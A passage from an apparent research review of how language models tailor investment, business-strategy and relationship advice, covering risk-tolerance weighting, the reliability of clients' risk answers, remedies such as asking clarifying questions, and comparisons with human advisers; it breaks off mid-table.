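The judges called the remaining comparisons ties. After searching, GPT-5.4 Nano's explanations looked much more personal, while its portfolios became more alike. The instructions made the models look up interest rates, market performance and economic conditions, which are the same for every client, so it's not surprising that the portfolios converged. The judges agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.44 to 0.58), but the contrast for Nano is too large for that to explain. An organisation that checked only whether a model's explanations mentioned the client's debts and tax position would have concluded that search made the advice more individual.

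### How much weight risk tolerance deserves

Ross and Lo regard heavy dependence on risk tolerance as a fault, but standard portfolio theory gives some support to it. Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues (2024), in *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?*, start from a textbook rule for the share of savings to hold in risky assets:

risky share = (1/*γ*) × (expected extra return / variance of the return)

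Here *γ* is the investor's aversion to risk, and the extra return is what stocks are expected to earn above a safe asset. If stocks are expected to earn an extra 5% a year with a standard deviation of 20%, the second part is 0.05/0.20² = 1.25. An investor with a *γ* of 2.5 should then hold 50% in stocks, and one with a *γ* of 5 should hold 25%. Everyone faces the same market, so investors' stock holdings differ only because of *γ*.

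Ross and Lo report that Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, tested 32 models on 64 investor profiles, found the same pattern of responding to stated risk tolerance, and considered it broadly appropriate in light of portfolio theory.

However, *γ* differs from the answer a client gives on a form. Rumpf and colleagues let *γ* depend on wealth and other circumstances, and people's answers to risk questions can change from year to year. Ross and Lo add that an adviser has to consider a client's capacity for risk as well as their willingness to take it. A client may sincerely describe themselves as aggressive but be unable to afford a loss because they need the money for a house next year. Theory therefore justifies giving risk tolerance a large weight, but not ignoring the timeline.

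The more basic difficulty is that an importance share depends on which clients the researcher invents. For example, an adviser might add 15 percentage points of stocks for each step up a four-level scale of risk tolerance and subtract half a point for each year of age. If the clients' ages run evenly from 25 to 75, age contributes a variance of about 52 to the recommended percentage of stocks. How much risk tolerance contributes depends on the levels in the sample.

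| Risk levels in the sample | Variance from risk tolerance | Variance from age | Share due to risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four, equally common | 281 | 52 | 84% |
| Only the middle two | 56 | 52 | 52% |

The adviser's rule is the same in both rows. Ross and Lo represented the four levels of risk tolerance, from conservative to aggressive, about equally, so risk tolerance varied enough in their sample to have a large effect on the advice. Savings ranged up to $8.2 million and were unrelated to income or age. Ross and Lo suggest repeating the work with profiles drawn from real household finances, which would show what drives the advice actual clients get. But real characteristics are correlated, so their effects would be harder to separate.

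A small share of the variance can also hide a substantial response. In the first row, age accounts for only 16% of the variance, yet the adviser recommends 25 percentage points less in stocks to a 75-year-old than to a 25-year-old with the same risk tolerance. Reporting the change in percentage points alongside the share would keep readers from concluding that the adviser ignores age.

The two kinds of surrogate don't measure importance on the same scale either. A forest's scores roughly follow variance, so in this example risk tolerance gets 84% of the importance and the feature concentration is 0.74. Regression weights are not squared, so the same rule gives risk tolerance 70% and a concentration of 0.58. Comparing two language models by this index is safe only if both have the same kind of surrogate.

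High concentration doesn't always indicate a fault, either. In GPT-4o's recommendations for tax-advantaged accounts, whether the client had an education goal accounted for 84% of the importance, and the index was 0.70. But one of the 20 products was a 529 plan, a US savings account whose tax benefits are for education costs. An adviser should recommend it mainly to people who are saving for education, so a competent human's recommendations would also depend strongly on that fact. The lowest possible score would be worse, because it would mean giving the client's marital status and level of education as much weight as the date when the client needs the money, which few advisers would do.

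### When one fact should limit another

Importance shares measure the effect of each fact separately, but advice should depend on the combination of a client's capacity and willingness to take risk. Suppose two advisers know only whether a client is cautious or aggressive and whether the client needs the money soon or in many years. They recommend putting the following percentages of the money in stocks.

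| Client | Adviser who adds | Adviser who caps |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious, needs the money soon | 20% | 20% |
| Cautious, needs it in many years | 50% | 20% |
| Aggressive, needs it soon | 50% | 20% |
| Aggressive, needs it in many years | 80% | 80% |

The first adviser adds 30 points to the recommended stock share for an aggressive attitude and another 30 for a long timeline. The second recommends a high share only if the client has both. If the four kinds of client are equally common, the two facts matter equally to each adviser's recommendation, and feature concentration is 0.50 for both advisers. Yet for an aggressive client who needs the money soon, the first adviser would recommend putting half of it in stocks and the second a fifth.

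When the effect of one fact depends on another, statisticians call it an *interaction*. *Sobol indices*, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, can measure it by dividing up the variance of the output. For a recommendation *Y* and a fact *X*, the two main indices are:

first-order index = Var(average *Y* at each value of *X*) / Var(*Y*)

total index = 1 − Var(average *Y* at each combination of the other facts) / Var(*Y*)

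The first-order index is the share of the variance that *X* explains alone. The total index also includes the variance that *X* explains jointly with other facts. For the adviser who adds, both indices are 50% for each fact, so there is no interaction. For the adviser who caps, each fact has a first-order index of 33% and a total index of 67%. The difference, a third of the variance, comes from the combination of facts.

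Ross and Lo did not report such an analysis. A random forest can reproduce interactions in its predictions, but its importance scores don't separate them from the effects of single facts. A common method of estimating both indices needs *n*(*k* + 2) runs, or 12,000 for ten facts and a base sample of 1,000. Calculating them from a surrogate that already predicts the recommendations well takes fewer runs of the language model.

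Sobol indices still depend on the sample, and they can't show which adviser is better. A third adviser who recommended 80% in stocks if *either* condition held would have the same indices as the one who caps, but would put most of an aggressive client's house deposit into stocks. A tester can use the indices to choose which combinations to examine. To judge whether the advice is suitable, the tester then has to look at the recommendations themselves, for example by changing an aggressive client's timeline.

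### Nine facts and three portfolios

*Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (Agliata and Hasso, June 2026) reports more favourable results for newer models. The study used a *conjoint experiment*, which varies several attributes together and infers from the choices how much each one counts. Agliata and Hasso tested GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 on 1,000 invented clients, five times each. Each client had $200,000 to invest, and the model had to pick a portfolio with 30%, 60% or 90% in stocks.

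The researchers varied nine attributes, including risk tolerance, timeline, goal, income and age. To measure the influence of each, they removed it from a statistical model of the recommendations and calculated how much worse the model fitted. A larger loss of fit means the attribute did more to explain the recommendations.

| Attribute | GPT 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
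| Risk tolerance | 7,144 | 6,831 | 4,987 |
| Timeline | 5,493 | 4,594 | 4,533 |
| Goal | 186 | 172 | 186 |
| Income | 154 | 128 | 88 |
| Age | 80 | 43 | 287 |

Risk tolerance had the largest effect on every model's advice, but the timeline was a close second, especially for Claude. This conflicts with the idea that language models inevitably reduce investment advice to one fact. It also suggests progress, since Fieberg, Hornuf and Streich found in *Using GPT-4 for Financial Advice* that GPT-4's portfolios changed rather little with the timeline.

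Better models may not fully explain why these results differ from Ross and Lo's, though. Agliata and Hasso used widely spaced timelines of 5, 15 and 30 years, stated each fact in a short paragraph and offered only three choices. Their measure is also a test statistic rather than a share of importance, so the numbers in the two studies aren't comparable. Testing GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on the same profiles would show whether the models account for the difference.

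Such numbers reveal little about the quality of the advice. In the row for the client's goal, GPT 5.5 and Claude both score 186, but changing the goal from saving for retirement to saving for education made GPT 5.5 recommend a more cautious portfolio and Claude a bolder one. The timeline was stated separately, so it can't explain the difference.

All three models recommended the same portfolio to only 72.9% of clients. For a 45-year-old man with moderate risk tolerance, a high income and 30 years until retirement, the estimated probability of recommending the boldest portfolio was 4% for GPT 5.5, 17% for Claude and 37% for Gemini. Random variation explains little of the disagreement, because each model gave the same answer all five times for 83% to 92% of clients.

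Agliata and Hasso also signalled gender and ethnicity through the client's name. Claude recommended slightly riskier portfolios to women, and Gemini recommended slightly more cautious ones to clients who were not white. These findings are tentative because the tests treated five nearly identical answers about the same client as independent evidence, which makes small effects look more certain than they are. When Gemini answered once per client at temperature zero, the effect of ethnicity was no longer statistically significant, although the smaller sample may be the reason. The effects of risk tolerance and the timeline are far too large for this problem to cast doubt on them.

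All three models gave slightly more cautious advice to older clients, even though the prompt already included the timeline. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency when GPT-5.2 answered questions that members of the public had written.

This analysis, like Ross and Lo's, did not look for interactions between the client's attributes, so we don't know whether a five-year timeline cancels the effect of an aggressive attitude or only reduces it. The question applies to the client in the published example, a 28-year-old with an aggressive attitude who is saving for a house deposit needed in five years.

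### How human advisers compare

Human advisers are a natural standard for judging these models, but their advice is often not closely tailored to the client either. *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2017) found that, in the portfolios of Canadian households, the adviser's identity explained considerably more of the variation in risk than client attributes such as risk tolerance, age and investment timeline. According to Rumpf and colleagues, the adviser's identity explained one and a half times as much as all the client characteristics together. Part of this effect may come from clients choosing advisers who share their outlook, since clients were not assigned to advisers at random.

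Rumpf and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning invented clients to advisers. In 2015, they asked more than 400 independent financial advisers in Germany and 450 members of the public who had passed a short finance quiz to recommend what share of a client's retirement money to put in risky assets. Each participant advised five clients, whose profiles each listed 14 characteristics.

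| Difference between clients | Professionals | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Most risk-tolerant compared with least | +21 points | +15 points |
| Over 65 compared with under 35 | −29 points | −12 points |

The first row shows the reported effect of one step multiplied by four, the number of steps on the scale. The professionals responded more strongly than the public to both facts, and age influenced their advice at least as much as risk tolerance did. Age played a much smaller role in the advice of most of Ross and Lo's models. The comparison is not quite fair to the models, because they received the timeline as a separate fact, whereas in the German profiles age was the main clue to how long the money would stay invested.

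The human advisers were also much less predictable than GPT-4o. Even after accounting for everything recorded about client and adviser, Rumpf and colleagues' statistical model left a standard deviation of about 28 percentage points unexplained, so two professionals could easily have given the same client very different advice. Some of the variation came from the advisers' own finances, because those who held more risky assets recommended more to others. For GPT-4o, 88% of the variation in stock recommendations was predictable from the profile. This consistency is an advantage only if the model's rule is a good one, because it applies the same rule to every client.

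The first direct comparisons of models and people used older systems. Hens and Nordlie (2024) compared bank experts' risk assessments with those of ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard, and found no significant difference for half of the client cases. Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025) ran a larger comparison in *Financial advice behavior*, using ten fictional wealthy clients and seven portfolios numbered from safest to riskiest. They collected recommendations from 190 professional advisers in late 2019 and early 2020, and later gave ChatGPT and Gemini the same clients. The professionals' average choice was 3.68. When the prompt included no details about the adviser, ChatGPT's average was 0.19 lower and Gemini's was 1.15 lower.

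Besides being more cautious overall, the models responded less to differences between clients than the professionals did. When Baeckström and Matkovskyy plotted the models' choices against the professionals', the slope was below 1. A slope of 0.6, for instance, would mean that where the professionals' choices for two clients were five portfolios apart, the model's were only three apart. The professionals' choices were not necessarily right, since advisers with more stocks in their own portfolios were more likely to recommend the riskiest options.

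The published version of the study covered nine models. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) reports that most of the set-ups were again more cautious and less responsive than the professionals, but some newer models recommended more risk. The most cautious set-up would have turned £100,000 into an estimated £189,100 over 20 years, compared with £230,700 for the average human recommendation. A typical adviser's fee of 1% a year would remove nearly all of that difference. These estimates measure the returns lost through caution but not under-response, because a model could recommend the right average risk while giving one client too much and another too little.

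For the same reason, the study's best result is less conclusive than it looks. One GPT-5.2 set-up closely matched the overall distribution of the professionals' recommendations, but the match would have been just as close if it had swapped the portfolios of the most cautious and most adventurous clients.

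## Asking the same client twice

An adviser that relies heavily on a client's stated risk tolerance, as Ross and Lo's models did, needs clients to state it consistently, and many don't. The US Survey of Consumer Finances asked the same households in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take. The four answers ranged from substantial risk for substantial returns to no risk. Among the 3,712 households in which the same person answered both times, 41% chose a different answer, and 7.5% moved by two or more levels.

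In October 2026, Bakshi and colleagues measured how these changes affect the advice models give. They described 800 of the households to seven models, giving the person's age and education and the household's income, net worth and financial assets, all as of 2007. Each household had two profiles that differed only in the risk answer, which came from 2007 in one and 2009 in the other. For each profile, the model had to recommend what percentage of the household's financial assets to hold in stocks. The *swing* is the average difference between a model's two recommendations, in percentage points.

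| Model | Swing, all clients | Swing, clients whose answer changed | Same prompt sent twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

The first column is lower than the second because it includes clients who gave the same answer both times. For someone with $100,000 in savings who changed their answer, the amount in stocks would typically differ by about $30,000.

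Bakshi and colleagues varied the prompt by telling the models to act in the client's best interest, having the client speak in the first person, and asking for a split between stocks, bonds and cash. None of these variations changed any model's swing by more than 2.5 points.

They also described 100 other households eleven times each, once for each answer on a 0-to-10 scale of willingness to take risk. Between the lowest and highest answers, the recommended stock share rose by 48 to 72 points, depending on the model. At an answer of 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for all 100 clients, whatever their age or wealth. In the actual portfolios of US households, the stock share differs by only about 11 points over the same range of answers, though these portfolios are a poor standard for good advice because many people never get round to adjusting their investments.

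### Some of the changes were real

A client who has really become more cautious should get more cautious advice, and many people had reason to become more cautious between 2007 and 2009. *Surveying the Aftermath of the Storm* (Bricker, Bucks and colleagues, 2011), the Federal Reserve's first report on the repeat interviews, found that 63% of families had lost wealth. The share of families unwilling to take any risk rose about twice as much among families that fell more than ten percentiles in the wealth ranking as among those that moved less.

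The audit kept each household's finances at their 2007 values to isolate the effect of the answer. So a family that turned cautious after losing half its savings would have received advice that reflected its new caution but assumed it still had the money, a combination no real client would present.

To avoid the effects of the crisis, Bakshi and colleagues repeated the test with 171 people from the Basel–Berlin Risk Study, who had rated their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10 on two occasions six months apart. For 36% of them, the rating changed by two points or more. The swing was 11 to 18 points, much as before, so the crisis can't be the main explanation. However, these profiles gave the models few facts to rely on besides the rating.

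### How far the advice should move

How closely an adviser should follow a client's answers depends on their *reliability*, the share of the variation in answers that comes from real differences in attitude. Reliability ranges from 0, when the answers are pure noise and an adviser should ignore them, to 1, when they measure attitudes perfectly and an adviser should follow them in full. If attitudes stay the same and the noise on one occasion is unrelated to the noise on the other, the correlation between the two sets of answers equals the reliability. In the US survey, that correlation was 0.47.

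The statistician Truman Kelley worked out how to use an unreliable score. The formula, which Brennan (2012), in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*, sets out, pulls each person's score towards the group average:

estimate = average + reliability × (score − average)

With a reliability of 1, everyone keeps their own score, and with a reliability of 0, everyone gets the average.

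A financial adviser can do better than the average, because a client's age, education, income and wealth give some indication of their attitude to risk. In the US survey, these facts predict 21% of the variance in the answers. Suppose the total variance is 100. Real attitudes account for 47 of it and noise for 53. The 21 that the facts predict must belong to the 47, since noise is by assumption unrelated to the facts. That leaves 79 that the facts don't predict, of which 26 is attitude and 53 is noise. When a client's answer differs from what the facts predict, the adviser should therefore believe 26/79 of the difference:

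λ = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.33

estimate = prediction from the facts + λ × (answer − prediction)

Suppose the four answers are numbered from 1 (no risk) to 4 (substantial risk), and a client's facts predict a 2. If the client answers 2, the estimate of their risk tolerance is 2. If the client answers 1 another time, the estimate is 2 + 0.33 × (1 − 2), or 1.67. A one-level change in the answer moves the estimate by only a third of a level. An adviser who would recommend 27 points more in stocks for each level of true risk tolerance should therefore change the recommendation by about 9 points.

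### Whether the models move too far

To apply this to a language model, Bakshi and colleagues needed to know how strongly the model would respond to a client's attitude if it could observe that attitude exactly. They approximated this by adding a line telling the model that answers to the question were very reliable. Five of the seven models responded about as strongly without the line as with it. Without the line, Claude Haiku 5.5 kept 89% of its response and Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept 77%, but under the formula they would have kept only 33%. The models' swings were between 2.4 times (Claude Sonnet 5.5) and 3.3 times (Mistral Large 4) as large as proper discounting would produce. If that is right, the models over-respond to a relevant fact.

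A factor of about three is almost built into the calculation. Any model that takes the answer at face value will come out near 1/λ, which is 1/0.33. The claim therefore rests on the value of λ and on the evidence that the models aren't already discounting, and it needs five assumptions:

- The answer is the client's attitude plus noise, and the noise is unrelated to the attitude.
- The noise is also unrelated to the client's age, education and finances.
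- The model's recommended stock share follows a straight line in the answer and the other facts.
- The correlation between the two answers measures their reliability.
- A model told that the answer is very reliable responds as it would to the client's true attitude.

The fifth is hard to check. The excess is smaller than it looks if the model ignores the line and keeps discounting the answer, but larger if the model treats the line as a request to rely on the answer more than it otherwise would, and either might happen.

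The fourth is the most doubtful, because real changes of mind also lower the correlation. If some of the 2007–09 changes were real, the reliability of the answers is higher than 0.47 and the advice should move further. The table shows the factor by which the swings are too large at different reliabilities.

| Assumed reliability | λ | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | The other six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 0.33 | 2.4 | 3.0–3.3 |
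| 0.57 | 0.46 | 1.8 | 2.2–2.4 |
| 0.68 | 0.59 | 1.4 | 1.7–1.8 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.1 | 1.3–1.5 |

The six-month correlation in the Basel–Berlin data gives a reliability of 0.57. If the reliability were 0.80, which is higher than Bakshi and colleagues have seen for any single question of this kind, Claude Sonnet 5.5's swing would be statistically compatible with proper discounting.

The best outside evidence supports the values in the middle of the table. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined 33 long-running surveys using a model that separates random error from real change. The average reliability of people's self-rated willingness to take risks was 0.61, and averages for different areas of life ranged from 0.52 to 0.66. If reliability is 0.6, the seven language models move between 1.6 and 2.2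 times as far as they should. "About twice" is therefore a safer summary than "about three times", though it still depends on the other assumptions.

The standard is each model's own view of how advice should depend on attitude, so a model that recommended far too much in stocks to everyone could meet it perfectly. Bakshi and colleagues don't claim that models do worse than human advisers, since a person who relied as heavily on one answer would produce the same swing. But they cite recent work by Rumpf and colleagues in which a language model responded to stated risk tolerance about three times as strongly as human advisers did.

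### Who gets the least stable advice

The swing was about twice as large for clients under 40 as for those aged 60 and over.

| Clients in 2007 | Swing, average of seven models | Share who changed their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 20.4 | 53% |
| 40 to 59 | 13.6 | 45% |
| 60 and over | 10.0 | 34% |
| Least wealthy third | 17.1 | 48% |
| Middle third | 14.5 | 44% |
| Wealthiest third | 11.2 | 40% |

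Younger people changed their answers more often, and the models' advice also shifted more when they did. In the test with eleven answers per household, each extra point of willingness raised the recommended stock share by 8.4 points for clients under 40 but only 5.2 points for those 60 and over. This is because the models limit how much stock they recommend to older clients. At the most adventurous answer, they recommended putting 85% of a younger client's money in stocks and 55% of an older client's.

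That limit is sensible because older clients usually have less time to recover from a loss. Advice to younger clients is unstable partly because the limit doesn't apply to them, so more of the noise in a young client's answer reaches the portfolio.

Once Bakshi and colleagues accounted for age, income and education, the link between wealth and the swing was no longer distinguishable from zero. Each extra decade of age was still associated with a swing 2.5 points smaller, and the least wealthy third were younger, with a median age of 40 against 55 for the wealthiest. The poorest households might be different, but the audit excluded anyone with less than $5,000 in financial assets.

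The meta-analysis by Bagaïni and colleagues only partly fits these age differences. It found that self-rated willingness to take risks is most stable in middle age, which agrees with young people's unsteady answers but not with old people's unusually steady ones. However, the two studies measure stability differently. The meta-analysis used the correlation between people's earlier and later answers, which can be low even when few answers change, if nearly everyone picks the most cautious one.

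### Warning the model that the answer is noisy

The easiest remedy is to tell the model that answers to the risk question are not very reliable. Bakshi and colleagues did this in a note, where they also wrote that about four in ten people chose a different statement a couple of years later. The swing fell by 4.0 to 8.7 points for six of the models, but by only 1.4 points for GPT-6.1 Sol. Claude Sonnet 5.5's swing fell from 11.2 points to 5.2, close to the 4.6 points the formula prescribes for it.

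The note had the serious side effect of moving recommendations for all clients towards a generic middle portfolio. The average recommended share in stocks rose from 4% to 22% for clients who had said they would take no financial risk, and fell by 6 to 8 percentage points for clients who gave the two boldest answers. Because cautious answers are common, average advice became riskier for six of the seven models. The models also gave more weight to the client's age, and for Mistral Large 4 the variation in advice due to age doubled.

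When the profile had few other facts, the note did even less good. In the Basel–Berlin test it reduced the swing for most models, but it reduced the differences between clients' portfolios at least as much. The ratio of the swing to those differences did not improve for any of the seven models and got worse for the two Claude models. A smaller swing alone therefore doesn't show that a remedy works.

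Asking extra questions had the same problem. Adding the client's answers about how likely they would be to invest in a growth fund, a conservative stock or government bonds cut the swing by 1.5 to 5.4 points, but for six of the models it reduced the differences between clients by about as much. It also lowered the average recommended stock share by 6 to 12 points.

Asking more questions may still help, because those three were about particular products and did not measure the same attitude three times. The Spearman–Brown formula, which is standard in test theory, predicts that averaging three equivalent questions, each with a reliability of 0.47, would give a score with a reliability of 0.73. Bagaïni and colleagues also found that measures with several questions were considerably more reliable than single questions. *Structural projections to the nucleus accumbens link to impulsive components*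 reports that a general score built from 39 measures in the Basel–Berlin study had a six-month reliability of 0.85, but few clients would complete that many measures to get a portfolio. Nobody has yet tested whether a good short questionnaire makes a language model's advice more consistent.

### Asking the client which answer is right

A warning weakens the model's response to every changed answer, whether the client made a mistake or had a change of heart. A human adviser who noticed the difference would probably ask about it. Bakshi and colleagues tested this with 200 of the households, treating each as a returning client whose 2007 answer was on file. They wrote three versions of what happened next:

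- The client repeats the earlier answer and confirms that nothing has changed.
- The client gives an answer one level away, then explains that they misunderstood the statements and that the earlier answer still holds.
- The client gives the same new answer, then explains that the change is deliberate.

The *unwanted swing* is the difference in advice between the first two versions, where the client's attitude is the same. The response to a confirmed change is how far the advice moves in the right direction between the first and third versions. A good adviser has a small unwanted swing and a large response.

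| How the model advised | Unwanted swing | Response to a confirmed change |
|---|---|---|
| At once, without asking | 33.5 | 33.2 |
| At once, with the warning about noise | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| After the question and the client's reply | 1.9 | 36.8 |
| With the question and reply pasted into a single prompt | 2.0 | 36.2 |

The swing is larger here than in the main audit because every client's answer changed. When a model advises at once, the prompt is the same whether the client made a mistake or had a change of mind, so the first two rows show nearly equal numbers in both columns. The warning roughly halved both. For all seven models, the question cut the unwanted swing to about the level of random variation and left the response intact. Pasting the same exchange into one prompt worked almost as well, so the benefit comes from the information in the client's reply rather than from having a conversation.

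The only flaw was a small shift in Claude Sonnet 5.5's advice. After the exchange, it recommended 2.8 points less in stocks to clients whose attitude had not changed, enough to fail one of the criteria the researchers had set in advance.

### Why real clients will be harder

The result is a best case because the researchers supplied the question and the client then stated outright which answer was correct. The model did not have to detect the conflict between the answers or decide to ask about it, so the test mainly measures whether a model accepts a clear explanation. The question also offered "uncertainty" as a possible reason for the difference, but none of the scripted clients chose it. Real clients often might, and the test does not show what the models would then recommend. A new client would also have no earlier answer to compare.

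People who talk to a model about investing are often confused. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025), volunteers played investors from written descriptions while a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, tried to identify their preferences. For a risk-taking investor, the model identified 53% of the preferences correctly, compared with 50% for guessing and 89% for a human expert. Some participants mixed up growth and value stocks, or asked for an industry that rises and falls with the economy but rejected companies that do so. The model also recorded preferences that the client hadn't expressed. A current model should do much better than 53%, even though its clients will be just as unclear about what they want.

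These misunderstandings also affected the participants' decisions. When the model had understood them, their ranking of four stocks agreed moderately with an expert's (a correlation of 0.48). When it had not, the correlation was −0.23, so the advice was probably steering them towards unsuitable stocks. They rated the personalised adviser about as highly as one that knew nothing about them, which suggests that clients can't be relied on to notice the problem.

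In other settings too, cooperative simulated users make a model look more capable than it is. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, gave the same 165 airline and shopping tasks to 451 people and to 31 models acting as customers. The customer-service agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers, who tended to be more polite and to give the agent everything it needed at the start. The gap may be a different size in financial advice, but real clients probably explain themselves less neatly than the scripted ones.

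### Correcting a client or overriding one

When a client refuses all risk and the adviser recommends 22% in stocks, a single answer can't show whether the adviser has corrected a mistake or overridden a wish. The recommendation may be closer to what the client wants if they ticked the wrong box, but if they meant to refuse risk, it exposes them to risk they didn't want.

Better statistics don't remove the problem. Kelley's method gives an estimated attitude of 1.67 for the client in the earlier example, who answers 1 but whose facts predict a 2. An adviser who adds 27 points of stocks per level would then recommend 18 points more than the client's own answer justifies, the same increase that the crude warning produced. Unlike the warning, Kelley's method moves bold clients down by as much as it moves cautious ones up, so the average barely changes, but a client who meant what they said can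 still get advice that doesn't fit their answer.

The method keeps errors small across many clients but is less accurate for those with unusual attitudes. Brennan explains that the estimate is biased for individuals because it tends to fall too close to their group's average. A person also has a separate estimate for each group they belong to. Two clients could both refuse all risk and receive different portfolios because one of them went to university. A bank might find it hard to explain to one of them why their refusal counted for less.

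An adviser can more easily defend overriding a client's bold answer than a cautious one. Only the client can say how much risk they are willing to take, but a limited capacity for loss is a good reason for the adviser to recommend less risk than the client wants. Being able to afford a loss is not a comparable reason to take a risk that the client has refused. Someone who refuses all risk at 30 because they misread the question could miss decades of growth, but that is a reason to ask them again rather than to buy stocks on their behalf.

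Bakshi and colleagues also prefer asking again, along with using several questions and averaging a returning client's past answers. They think a company that still wants to discount the answer should calculate the discount in its own software instead of leaving it to a line in the prompt. The company could then check the size of the adjustment and explain it to the client, who could object.

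## Comparing recommendations across many situations

Asking a model about the same client's problem twice shows how consistent its advice is for that client, but not whether it gives nearly everyone the same recommendation. Detecting that requires comparing the model's answers to hundreds or thousands of different problems.

### The same strategy for every company

The finding that models recommend the same fashionable business strategies to almost every company comes from Romasanta, Thomas and Levina, who called the habit "trendslop" in *Harvard Business Review* in March 2026. They tested seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, in 15,000 simulations, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*. In each one, the model had to choose between two strategies. The University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy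 Consulting* lists the seven choices:

- exploring new opportunities or exploiting existing strengths
- centralising or decentralising
- the short term or the long term
- competing or collaborating
- radical or incremental change
- differentiation (selling something distinctive) or commodification
- automating jobs or augmenting the people who do them

Nearly all the models recommended differentiation, augmentation and the long term. They mostly kept to those answers when the researchers reworded the question or changed the type of company, for example from a start-up to a conglomerate. The models split most clearly over whether to explore or exploit, with ChatGPT tending to favour exploring while other models leaned towards exploiting. Describing the company in detail changed the recommendations only modestly, by about 11% according to the newsletter Weekly AI Marketing Brief.

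When the researchers didn't force a choice, the models often recommended both strategies at once. The Duisburg-Essen summary calls this the "hybrid trap", because strategy scholars consider such mixtures risky. Since few managers would forbid a mixed answer, the forced choices don't show what advice a manager would normally get.

### Why an even split is the wrong benchmark

Romasanta, Thomas and Levina reasonably expected a model that used the details of each situation to vary its choices, but those choices need not divide evenly between the two options. If augmenting workers is the better choice for 90% of companies, a perfect adviser will recommend it 90% of the time. Tossing a coin would split the recommendations about evenly while ignoring the details of each situation.

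Alonso (2026) asked 42 models to choose between two ordinary words, neither of which was meant to be correct, and collected 48,316 answers. The models often favoured a particular word or a particular position in the list. Some of the imbalance in the strategy study's answers may reflect similar biases rather than a judgement about business.

The 11% shift is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Suppose a researcher describes nine companies, only one of which ought to compete on price, the unfashionable answer. A perfect adviser would depart from the fashionable answer only for that company, or about 11% of the time. An adviser that departed from it at random 11% of the time would produce the same average. To tell the two advisers apart, the researcher has to know which company ought to compete on price, and labels such as "start-up" and "conglomerate" don't provide enough information to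 determine that.

A stronger test would use companies where the unfashionable strategy is plainly right, such as a quarry whose gravel is identical to its rivals' and whose customers always take the lowest bid. According to the Duisburg-Essen summary, the models preferred long-term strategies even when a company's survival might depend on short-term measures. If a model advised a firm that can't pay next month's wages to invest for the next decade, that would be a clear case of prior dominance. The failure rate on a few dozen such cases would be more informative than thousands of trials in which either answer might be right.

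The names of the options are also a problem. "Commodification" usually describes something that happens to a company when buyers stop seeing any difference between its product and a rival's. Few managers would choose that, but they might choose cost leadership, the established strategy of producing more cheaply than anyone else. A model that rejects "commodification" may still recommend competing on low costs. The researchers attribute the bias partly to the positive and negative associations of such words. If they are right, some of the bias comes from over-responding to wording rather than neglecting the company's circumstances. Describing each option in neutral terms would address that part, and is easier than making a model read a company description more carefully.

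Forced choices can depend on the order of the options, too. In an experiment described by Columbia Business School, AI tools had to decide which of two sets of items was more similar to a third. Over 64,800 trials, they chose the first set 64% of the time. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) found that models comparing job applicants favoured the first when all of them were strong, but later ones when they were weaker. Presenting every pair in both orders and averaging the results removes the effect from the average.

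None of this shows that the models were using the company descriptions well. Seven models from competing developers gave much the same answers to most of the questions, so a manager who asks a second model will often get the same answer. The introduction to a special issue of *Strategy Science*, *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), is more favourable and points to early signs that current models can generate and assess strategic proposals. The two views are compatible, because a model could write a good plan for whichever strategy a manager named and still recommend the same strategy to every manager.

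### When the crowd says to leave

Everyday advice has a benchmark that the strategy study lacked, because on some websites thousands of people reply to personal problems and vote on each other's replies. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compared the most popular substantial reply to each of 11,565 posts on r/relationship_advice, a Reddit forum, with the advice of four models. The models received the text of the post and no instructions. All four were low-cost models, one each from DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, so the results may not hold for leading models.

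In one post, a woman writes that her husband monitors her phone, criticises her friendships and times her trips to the grocery store. The top reply calls this controlling behaviour and tells her to start making an exit plan. GPT-4.1-nano suggests an open conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counselling.

To measure the difference across all the posts, van Nuenen counted words and phrases that suggest leaving, such as "leave", "break up" and "walk away", and those that suggest staying, such as "stay", "communicate" and "compromise". The *leave ratio* is the first count divided by the sum of both. A similar ratio measures certainty by comparing confident words such as "definitely" with hedges such as "might". The popular replies scored 0.42 for certainty, and the models scored between 0.15 and 0.28.

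The most important comparison involves 153 posts on which the forum largely agreed, meaning that at least 70% of the substantial replies used language about leaving. Many of these posts describe abuse, infidelity or threats to someone's safety.

| Source of the advice | Leave ratio, all posts | Leave ratio, 153 high-agreement posts | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular reply | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.29 |
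| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
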